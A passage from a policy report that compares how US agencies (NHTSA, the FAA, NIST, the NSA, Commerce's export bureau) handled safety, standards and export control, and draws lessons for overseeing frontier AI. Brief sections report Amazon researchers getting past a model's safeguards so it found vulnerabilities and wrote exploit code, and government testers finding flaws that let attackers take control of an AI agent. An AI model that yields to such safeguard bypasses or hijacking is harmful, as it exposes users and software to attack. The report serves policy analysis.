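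Mashaw and Harfst attribute much of this to the courts. Between 1968 and 1978, NHTSA lost six of the ten cases in which companies challenged its rules, including those on antilock brakes and on airbags and automatic seat belts. Companies could sue before they had to comply with a rule, and judges wanted evidence that the required technology worked in real-world use. But the rules were meant to require technology that was not yet in use, so such evidence could hardly exist.

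The public also resisted the agency. One of the court decisions left in place a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. Safety advocates thought it might save 10,000 lives a year, but drivers hated it and sent Congress a flood of complaints. In 1974 Congress banned the agency from requiring the device or any seat belt buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds.

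NHTSA had much more success with recalls. Judges let it prove a defect by showing that a safety-related part had failed more than a trivial number of times, even if the agency couldn't explain the failures or point to an injury. Congress made companies pay for the repairs and gave the agency the power to subpoena documents. Recalls covered about 15 million vehicles between 1966 and 1970, and more than 39 million between 1976 and 1980.

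NHTSA began issuing new rules again around 2000, mainly because Congress demanded them, but they were much less ambitious than its earlier ones. They mostly required technology that automakers were already installing or planned to install, such as electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids. Companies therefore had little reason to sue. The agency also relies on crash-test ratings for car buyers, voluntary agreements with industry and unenforceable guidelines.

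Mashaw and Harfst see this as a successful adaptation by an agency that had to satisfy judges, Congress, the White House, automakers and drivers at once. It fits reputation theory well, because the agency did more of what its audiences praised and less of what they attacked. It also shows that an agency can be comfortable without being very useful. Mashaw and Harfst argue that deferring to the industry's timetable on airbags may well have led to deaths, and a study for Congress found that vehicle failure caused only 2.4% of accidents, so recalls can prevent only a small share of them.

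Some researchers are more positive about recalls. One economic model that Mashaw and Harfst cite suggests that a recall reduces accidents involving the recalled car model by about 10% on average. This is hard to reconcile with the 2.4% figure unless recalled cars are much more dangerous than others or their owners start driving more carefully. The law professor Cary Coglianese told senators in 2013 that the data didn't support claims that rulemaking had slowed and recalls had surged. But a count of rules can miss what matters most, because a rule that requires what companies already do counts the same as one that forces them to invent something.

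During the same years, courts deferred to the FDA but not to NHTSA. One likely reason is that drug companies had to prove their case to the FDA before selling a drug, whereas NHTSA had to convince a judge before automakers changed anything. If an AI law relied on general rules that developers could challenge before they took effect, it could meet the same resistance. Developers would argue, often correctly, that the required safeguards had never worked at scale.

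### The General Motors ignition switch

An agency that depends on recalls has to find defects quickly, and NHTSA often hasn't. In the early 2000s, General Motors began selling small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving. The engine then shut off, the steering and brakes lost power assistance, and the airbags wouldn't inflate in a crash. GM engineers knew about the weak switch for about a decade before the company recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014. A compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths.

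GM hid a good deal, but NHTSA also overlooked evidence it had. In 2007 a member of its staff proposed investigating why airbags in these cars were failing, and the agency decided against it. It looked again in 2010 and still chose not to investigate. Its files already contained a report by a Wisconsin state trooper who had examined a fatal crash and, without access to any of GM's internal documents, correctly suggested that the switch's position might have kept the airbags from inflating.

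In 2014 NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the most the law then allowed. That was a small amount for a company with annual sales of more than $150 billion, and it can't have done much to make other automakers report defects sooner.

The inspector general's 2015 audit found that the failure involved several lapses by NHTSA's defects office. The office did not check whether automakers' reports were complete, lacked staff with the right statistical training, and set aside about nine in ten consumer complaints after a quick first reading. The inspector general made 17 recommendations. A 2023 audit found that the office was still missing its own deadlines for completing investigations.

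Many proposals for AI oversight include incident reporting, and the GM case suggests how it can go wrong. Reports are useful only if someone who understands the technology reads them and looks for patterns. An AI overseer with a few dozen staff could easily collect thousands of reports from developers and users and still miss the important one.

### Automated driving

Self-driving cars have tested the system again, because companies can put much of the technology on the road without NHTSA's permission. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) defends this arrangement as agile enough to support both safety and innovation. It avoids the long delays that approval can bring, but it also means that the agency learns what the software does at the same time as other road users.

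In June 2021, NHTSA tried to learn about crashes faster by ordering companies to report those involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Companies initially had to report the most serious crashes within a day. In 2025 the Trump administration extended that deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes. The order needed no new law and did not involve approving products, so it is a good example of what an agency can do without a veto over them.

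The data have been useful but hard to interpret. Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, so Tesla learns of more crashes than rivals whose cars don't. A simple count of reported crashes would therefore make the best-informed company look the most dangerous. The same would happen with AI if developers had to report incidents, because those with good monitoring would report incidents that careless developers miss.

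NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after cars using it hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars by sending them a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. By April 2024, NHTSA had learned of at least 20 crashes in updated cars and opened a new inquiry into whether the fix worked. In October 2025 it began investigating nearly 2.9 million Teslas over reports that a more advanced system had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

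A software recall is much faster than a mechanical one, and a developer could repair an AI model on its own servers in the same way. But the Autopilot case shows that a company can deliver a fix to almost every car within weeks without anyone knowing whether it solves the problem.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, and NHTSA both responded to the same crash involving Cruise, GM's driverless taxi company. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit within about three weeks and accused the company of misrepresenting its safety. NHTSA opened an investigation and reached a settlement with a $1.5 million fine almost a year after the crash. Unlike NHTSA, the DMV had a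 permit it could suspend, though it had no more expertise.

Waymo, which runs the largest American driverless taxi service, recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. In January 2026 NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo's published data suggest that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so a slow approval process for them might have led to more deaths than it prevented. This argument is much harder to make for technology whose safety nobody has measured as well.

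### A veto and an information problem

The FAA had a veto but delegated much of the checking, while NHTSA could only act after learning about defects, which it did late. In both cases, engineers at a company knew about a fatal flaw years before the regulator understood it. A veto is therefore less useful than it seems if the company controls what the regulator knows. It still gives the regulator leverage, though. After the FAA grounded the MAX, Boeing had to spend twenty months satisfying the agency before the plane could fly again. NHTSA has never had that kind of leverage over an automaker.

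Agencies also face more pressure when harm is visible. When an airliner crashes, more than a hundred people may die at once, and the world's press asks who approved the plane. Road crashes in America kill nearly 40,000 people a year, mostly one or two at a time. The 124 deaths linked to GM's switch were about one in every 3,000 road deaths over a decade, too few for newspaper readers to notice, and NHTSA came under little pressure until GM announced the recall. An AI overseer would probably feel strong pressure to prevent a spectacular cyberattack, but much less to look for harms scattered among millions of users.

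Aviation also has an independent investigator, which road safety mostly lacks. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every airliner crash in the United States, but it doesn't certify planes or fine companies. Because it is independent of the FAA, it can fault the regulator, as it did after the panel blew off the Alaska Airlines plane. The board investigates only a few car crashes each year. In the GM case, it took a lawyer for one victim's family, and an engineer he hired, to discover that the company had quietly changed the switch.

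## Case histories: NIST, the NSA and the Commerce Department's export bureau

NIST, the NSA and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security might get all or part of the job of overseeing frontier AI, so their records bear directly on the question. The FAA's history is only an analogy, because nobody proposes giving it the job. NIST and the NSA have also worked together on a standard for generating random numbers, and the collaboration damaged both agencies' reputations.

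### How a laboratory without legal power gets its way

NIST opened in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It can order very few people to do anything, and most of its influence comes from other people choosing to use its work. Federal agencies must use the encryption methods it approves, for example, so companies that want to sell software to the government build those methods in. Few companies want to maintain a second version for everyone else, so banks, phone makers and foreign firms end up with the same encryption.

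They mostly do so willingly, because NIST has often let outsiders attack proposed designs before choosing one. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a new cipher. They entered fifteen designs in 1998 and spent a little over two years trying to break one another's work before NIST picked a Belgian one. That cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard, now protects a large share of the world's data.

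NIST can also put pressure on companies just by publishing measurements. In 2019 it reported on 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. NIST set no limit on errors, but it named the developers, and they had to explain themselves to customers. Testing was voluntary, though, and Amazon had not submitted its product, which was among the most controversial. An AI tester that relies on volunteers would also miss any system whose developer chose not to submit it.

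The laboratory once had to defend a test result against its own department. In the early 1950s its scientists found that AD-X2, a powder supposed to revive car batteries, did nothing useful. The small company that made the powder complained to Congress, and in March 1953 the new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced out the laboratory's director, Allen Astin. Weeks thought the scientists had ignored how the powder fared in the market. Scientists across the country protested, and hundreds of Astin's staff reportedly threatened to resign. Weeks reinstated Astin within months, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences later upheld the tests.

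The dispute over battery powder is probably the closest precedent for a safety tester inside the Commerce Department. The scientists won, but they had a reputation built over fifty years, and their opponent was a seller of battery powder with little power. A new AI office would have no such reputation and would face stronger opponents.

### The random-number standard

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, and an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can read the messages without breaking the cipher. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved ways to generate random numbers. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was roughly a thousand times slower than the others, and people questioned why anyone would use it.

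The method uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Adding a point to itself s times is easy, but working out s from the result is practically impossible. The standard fixed two points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s, and in each round it computes

output = x(sQ) and next secret = x(sP),

where x( ) is a point's horizontal coordinate. It also drops 16 bits from each output.

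Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person sees one output and tries all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, one of which gives the point sQ. Multiplying that point by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

and the horizontal coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret. A little more output is enough to tell the right guess from the wrong ones, and after that everything the generator produces is predictable. Nobody without d can do this, and nobody can tell by looking at P and Q whether someone has kept d.

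NIST had some warning. In 2004 one of its cryptographers, John Kelsey, asked a colleague on the project where Q came from. In an email that later became public, the colleague answered that Q was essentially a public key made from some random private key. He added that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating Q more openly. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed at a conference how the trick with d would work, without accusing anyone of using it. NIST still left Dual_EC_DRBG in place. The standard let users generate their own points, but products that needed federal certification had to use the ones supplied.

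In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica published stories based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The stories described an NSA program that cost about $250 million a year and tried, among other things, to weaken commercial encryption. The Times reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG and had become the standard's sole editor. Within days NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made the method the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

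The NSA has never admitted to a back door, and nobody outside the agency has shown that it kept d. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, its former research director, called the agency's failure to drop the method after 2007 regrettable. But the indirect evidence for a back door is strong, and the design was dangerous whatever the NSA intended. Juniper, which makes network equipment, used the method with its own Q. In 2012 somebody secretly changed the Q in Juniper's code, and the company didn't disclose this until December 2015. Whoever made the change could probably have read traffic that Juniper's customers thought was private.

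### Why NIST got the blame

NIST asked seven outside experts to review its cryptography work, including Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet, and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption. In July 2014 they reported that NIST had depended too much on the NSA's expertise. They wanted NIST to hire more cryptographers, document its decisions in public, and be able to judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST had already removed Dual_EC_DRBG from the draft of its revised standard, and it published the final version without the algorithm in 2015. In 2016 it adopted written principles for developing standards, including a commitment to identify NSA employees who contribute to them. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

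No evidence has emerged that NIST's staff set out to weaken its standards. They trusted the NSA, which knew more than they did, and NIST's reputation suffered for it. Many engineers moved to Curve25519, an elliptic curve by the academic cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, partly because they no longer trusted NIST's other curves, even though nobody had found a back door in them. NIST eventually approved Curve25519.

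The NSA's involvement can also be helpful. In the 1970s it changed part of the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher designed by IBM, and critics suspected a back door for years. Around 1990, academics rediscovered a powerful method of attack and found that the altered part resisted it unusually well. The NSA had also pushed for a shorter key, however, which did weaken the cipher. So a standards body can benefit from a security agency's help, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether the agency is helping or sabotaging the standard. They found out after about fifteen years in the 1970s case, and through a leak in the case of Dual_EC_DRBG.

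This is a serious objection to having a standards body and a security agency run AI tests jointly. If NIST used a secret NSA test for hacking ability, developers and foreign governments couldn't check whether the test was fair, or whether the NSA had asked NIST to leave a finding out. NIST would still have to explain the results. The outside experts' advice applies here as well. NIST can take the NSA's advice more safely if it employs enough people who could do the work without the NSA's help.

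### A contest that anyone could enter

Large enough quantum computers would break much of the encryption now in use. In December 2016 NIST called for replacements. It received 82 proposals, accepted 69 for the first round, and published the designs so that anyone could try to break them. In early 2022 the researcher Ward Beullens broke a version of Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer two Belgian researchers broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both breaks came after years of review but before NIST had told anyone to rely on the designs. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024.

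Bernstein sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA, and later argued that NIST had overestimated the security of one version of the contest's winning design. NIST disagreed. Bernstein had helped develop competing designs, so he wasn't neutral, but he had the expertise to check the numbers. A decade after the Snowden stories, people still listened when a well-known cryptographer accused NIST of hiding the NSA's influence.

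On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack that one of its AI models had found. The attack works on certain problems related to those behind two of the three standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break either standard, though the panel expected the attack to improve. On December 3, NIST announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

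This was only a mild test of NIST's standing, because people could rely on the panel instead. NIST would need more trust to be believed if outside experts disagreed with it. But the episode reflects well on NIST's methods, since the standards were public enough for outsiders to judge within days, and the third standard uses different mathematics in case the first two fail. The Record reported that in the same week, American officials urged a faster switch to the new encryption because of separate discoveries about the encryption now in use. Those discoveries were unpublished, so people who followed the advice had to trust the officials.

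### What the NSA is good at

The NSA is widely thought to employ more mathematicians than any other employer in the United States. It has secure buildings, cleared staff and decades of experience in breaking into computers, so it could start measuring a model's hacking ability long before a new agency could. It sometimes shares its skills openly. In 2019 it released Ghidra, a free tool for taking software apart, which security researchers around the world now use. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital signatures, and for the first time let the company credit it publicly.

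The NSA's weakness is that few people can check what it does. In June 2013 the Snowden documents revealed that the agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Three months earlier, the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, had denied in an open Senate hearing that the NSA knowingly collected data on millions of Americans. The government defended the program as vital to stopping terrorists. In 2014 a federal privacy board with access to classified files found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law didn't authorize the program, and Congress ended the bulk collection that year.

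Throughout, the NSA had secret oversight from a special court, which approved the collection, and from the congressional intelligence committees, which received briefings. But in a 2011 opinion, declassified only after the leaks, Judge John Bates of that court complained that officials had substantially misrepresented the scope of a major collection program for the third time in less than three years. The judges depended on the NSA for their facts. A judge hearing an AI company's appeal against a classified test result might have the same problem.

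Distrust of the NSA can also make people reject work that may be sound. The agency designed two ciphers, Simon and Speck, for small devices and asked the International Organization for Standardization to adopt them. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, objected, and several cited the Snowden documents. The organization turned the ciphers down the next year, although nobody had published a practical break of either one. If the NSA ran America's AI tests, allied governments might reject the results even if the testing was careful.

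The NSA's distance from ordinary politics protects it less than one might expect. In April 2025 President Trump fired its director, General Timothy Haugh, without a public explanation. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, said she had urged the president to do it because Haugh was disloyal. Firing the head of an agency with more public supporters would at least have been politically harder.

### Who gets told about a software flaw

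The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, which often run the same software. When it discovers a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker, who will fix it for everyone, including America's enemies. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy, which leaves hospitals and banks exposed.

The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017, to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. An agency that finds a new flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA itself runs, and recommends one or the other. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within a business day. They have five business days to object, and the agencies are supposed to discuss any disagreement within another seven. A board that includes the Departments of Commerce, Treasury, Energy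 and Homeland Security as well as the CIA and the Pentagon then tries to reach consensus, and votes if it can't. Members are meant to consider how widely people use the software, how likely somebody else is to find the flaw, how valuable it is for intelligence, and what would happen to American companies and alliances if the secret came out. The rules favor disclosure but exempt some flaws that the government obtained under confidentiality agreements.

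The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the security flaws that went through its internal review. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it counts serious and minor flaws equally and doesn't show how long the agency had used them before disclosing them. In 2025, Senator Ron Wyden released the first public figures for the whole government. They showed that officials had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, ten of which had come up in earlier years, but didn't include how many flaws the government was still keeping secret.

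The most expensive known failure involved a flaw in Windows. The NSA had exploited it for more than five years, according to the Washington Post, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tool for doing so. The NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017, and the group published the tool a month later. In May, attackers whom the United States later identified as North Korean used it to spread WannaCry to more than 200,000 computers, disrupting about a third of the hospital trusts in England. NotPetya, an attack the following month, used the same tool and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. The victims share the blame because they hadn't installed the fix, but they would have had years longer to do so if the NSA had warned Microsoft earlier.

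A panel that President Obama appointed after the Snowden leaks recommended in December 2013 moving the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency. In 2016 the NSA instead merged its defensive and spying directorates, arguing that each side learned from the other. In 2019 it set up a new cybersecurity directorate, still under the NSA's director. The same dispute over splitting an agency arose with reactors and oil rigs, but outsiders cannot measure how much either of the NSA's missions suffers.

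Testing AI models would make the conflict worse. If a model under test found a dangerous flaw in software that runs water plants, a NIST tester would want the software's maker to fix it, but an NSA tester would first have to ask colleagues whether they could use it. It's also unclear whether the process would cover a trick for getting past an AI model's own safeguards, which a spy agency might want to keep for use against foreign customers of the same model. A developer that suspected the NSA of keeping such tricks might share less with its testers, even though the NSA is probably better at finding them than anyone else in the government.

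### An export bureau that frustrates both sides

Before 1987, the same Commerce Department agency licensed sensitive exports and promoted exports. A new bureau, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security, then took over the licensing. The officials who license exports and those who promote them still answer to the commerce secretary. The bureau's mission statement, printed at the foot of its press releases, combines national security with economic objectives.

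Between 2013 and 2024, the export bureau's work expanded with new controls on advanced chips and sanctions on Russia. Over the same period, Export Administration, the part of the bureau that writes rules and issues licenses, gained one position, for a total of 218, while enforcement gained 76, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million, or 10.5% of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Congress later increased the bureau's budget by 23% for 2026, mostly for enforcement.

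TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation, reported that the bureau had lost 101 employees, or 19%, since 2024. Ten of the twelve most senior posts in Export Administration had changed hands since the start of 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren collected further figures in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July.

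| | 2023 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| License applications processed | nearly 38,000 | 30,500 (2025) |
| Average processing time | 38 days | 62 days (2025) |
| Companies and others added to the Entity List | 465 | 0 or 4 (2026, to late July) |

The Entity List names foreign companies that Americans need a license to export to. Warren's letter says in one place that there have been no additions since October 2025 and in another that there were four in 2026, but either would be a very steep drop.

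A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that applications had fallen by 15% and that a 43-day government shutdown had slowed the work. Bloomberg's other sources said processed licenses had fallen by 25%. If both percentages are right, the bureau processed about 12% fewer licenses per application received, so the drop in applications explains much of the decline but not all of it.

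The same investigation reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, insisted on being able to block nearly every license, although his predecessors rarely looked at individual ones. When chip companies complained about delays, he told them to call him. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final word too. The person familiar with operations called the account of Lutnick's role false and denied that closer control had caused a backlog. A White House spokesman praised a "nimble and hands-on approach" and said the days of rubber-stamping were over. A regulator that settles routine cases by telephone favors companies whose calls its chief will take, and this hurts its procedural reputation even if every decision is right.

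The Departments of Defense, State and Energy help review license applications. Officials at reviewing agencies, too, complained to the GAO that the bureau had sometimes removed agreed license conditions without consulting them. The bureau said those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

Exporters complained about the bureau, even though reputation theory in its simplest form would predict that an export bureau in a business-friendly department will be too easy on them. In a US-China Business Council (2026) survey of just 21 companies, 57% said communication from licensing officers was unreliable. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the department was stressing enforcement and talking to industry less. The bureau appeared to be making delay errors with routine shipments to allies while, according to officials elsewhere in the government, making a serious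 release error with chips that were ending up in Chinese hands.

### The chip crackdown that waited

Export rules restrict which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy, but for several years those companies could rent the restricted chips in data centers abroad. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought many Nvidia chips, was suspected of sending some to China, which it has denied.

The main account of what happened inside the government is *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi 2026), a November 11 Axios article based on interviews with six high-level sources. The sources said that President Trump had approved action against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips in May, in August and on November 5, and that Lutnick and Kessler had resisted each time. At the November meeting, the trade representative and the secretaries of the treasury, defense and state all wanted to go ahead. Lutnick warned that it would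 start a trade war with China. Trump sided with the others, and Lutnick then offered to "develop some options and come back."

A Commerce spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest of the story. Two days later, Bessent confirmed part of it on television. He said four departments or offices had for months favored putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, but "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) called this an unusually public rebuke.

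The Commerce Department gave its fullest reply on November 16, in its *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). It had opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and sent agents to the company's premises in Singapore that June. The Justice Department then took the lead on a criminal case. This may answer a charge Senator Maria Cantwell repeated in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), that Commerce had reportedly suspended its investigation after hearing from Nvidia's general counsel. The statement credited Lutnick's leadership, although by its own dates the investigation began before he took office. It didn't explain why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List.

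The new rule came out on November 15, ten days after the Oval Office meeting. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that the exporter knows will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licenses for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and repeals most of a Biden-era rule, including its export category for the weights of AI models. The new rule took effect on November 19, before the public could comment. Later that month the bureau put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026)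 reports that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't assert that any occurred.

Commerce had apparently been working on a rule of this kind for some time, since The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described it as overdue. The scandal probably determined when the rule appeared, which fits the finding that the FDA's enforcers moved faster when their press got worse. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Regulators very rarely announce that somebody else wrote their rules, and this was the most important chip rule of the year, issued by the bureau with the legal authority and the specialists.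 Perhaps Commerce wanted to avoid blame from exporters, or perhaps Treasury and the council wanted the credit.

It is unclear whether this was capture. Nvidia lobbied hard for looser controls on China and policy moved its way, so two of Carpenter and Moss's conditions look plausible. The third, that the company's efforts caused a good part of the change, is much less certain. Trump himself had agreed to let Nvidia sell older but still powerful chips to China in return for a 25% tariff, and Lutnick's stated fear of a trade war is a normal concern for a commerce secretary. Former officials interviewed for CBS News's *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) complained of "chaos" and "micromanaging," which would slow decisions of every kind even without Nvidia's lobbying.

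The disagreement within the cabinet is more informative about where to put an AI office than the question of capture is. Statistical studies struggle to separate a department's influence from the wishes of the politicians who set it up. In this case, several departments served the same president and were considering the same company at the same time, and only the one that promotes trade held back. It could do so for months because it controlled the paperwork, even though an interagency committee formally decides who goes on the list. This is a single case, most of the details come from unnamed officials, and a different secretary might have acted in May. But a bill that puts an AI regulator under the commerce secretary would give whoever holds that post the same ability to delay a decision.

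## Frontier AI oversight observed, 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration founded the government's AI testing center in November 2023 within NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. The center has stayed there, but it has lost several directors, stopped publishing some of its work and been given a very different official purpose. Its location alone can't explain those changes, so its history is a useful check on claims about where AI oversight belongs.

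### One office, three names

The center opened as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their new models, and that November it and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of an Anthropic model. The agreements were voluntary, and the companies could ignore the findings.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. NIST (2025) announced that the center would be industry's main contact in the government, which put companies first among its audiences. A few days earlier, Lutnick had said at an awards ceremony that people wanted somewhere to find out whether a model was safe, but that "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

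Lutnick had changed the center's official purpose, but apparently not its organizational identity, and its scientists seem to have carried on much as before. In September 2025 NIST disclosed that they had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws could take control about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described giving American and British testers access to its systems at several stages of development. By May 2026 the center reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people think the center has some of the best technical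 staff in Washington.

Its leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. ABC News reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months and that the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. In May the Commerce Department removed a description of the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explaining why.

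The center's regular budget is $10 million a year. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and reports that the British institute has almost six times as much. ABC News reports that the British institute has eight times as much, but compares it with the $10 million regular budget. Both estimates therefore imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year.

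The third name, CAISSI, came in the fall of 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies on September 29 to call AI "Super Intelligence." NIST's page lists almost the same duties as in 2025, with the new term substituted, so the 2025 change mattered far more.

### Who does what under the June order

The text of the June 2 executive order on the White House website doesn't mention the testing center. It requires the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA to develop the classified test of hacking ability together, and to consult the White House's cyber and science officials and the director of NIST. The NSA's director is also supposed to consult some of these officials before designating a "covered frontier model."

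The Treasury is a surprising choice, because it isn't known for testing software. The most likely explanation is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worried early about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial system. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) quoted a source saying that companies and infrastructure operators trusted Bessent "as a sober actor." Reputation theory mostly concerns agencies, but here a secretary's personal standing seems to have won his department a role that its expertise would not have won. The order also put the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse where agencies and companies find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

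The order covers only part of frontier AI oversight. A model that could help make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers, but only under its voluntary agreements.

Participation in the order's scheme is voluntary too. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government up to 30 days of early access, and help choose the outside partners that get access next. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers might not know in advance whether a model qualifies, because the criteria are secret. It also thought foreign developers might hesitate to give their models to an American spy agency.

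### How Fable 5 went offline

The government faced its first hard case before the new process existed. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted organizations. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, then found a way around those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

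According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Bessent was the first official to hear of this from Amazon. On June 12, Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at Trump's direction, and the Commerce Department sent its letter restricting foreign nationals' access. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so complying meant taking the models offline. When Amodei realized this and called back, Lutnick told him that this was the goal. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

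Officials and reporters disagree about how much the government's own testers influenced the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said the job belonged to CAISI, S&P Global reported. But according to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and its findings had little influence. Politico listed seven officials who first weighed in, none of them from CAISI. Fall began holding technical meetings only on the following Monday.

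David Sacks, Trump's chief AI adviser until earlier that year, gave the administration's side, saying officials acted reluctantly after Amodei refused what they asked, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). None of these accounts suggests that the testers made the decision. Trump and a small group around him appear to have made it, and Lutnick carried it out.

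The decision may well have been a delay error. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but outside security experts made a similar point in an open letter. The fix, a new filter, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. The officials had a warning from one of Anthropic's own investors about a model that was three days old, so a short pause to investigate was reasonable, but it is harder to justify using a letter about foreigners to take the product away from everyone.

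CAISI's own opinion is unclear. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a flaw. A published CAISI report might have settled the matter, but that same month the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments.

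Kessler testified that a letter of this kind doesn't need formal approval from the other departments that review ordinary export licenses. Commerce had testers in one office and legal power in another, and sharing a department did not ensure that the testers' findings guided how Commerce used that power.

### Pressure on OpenAI

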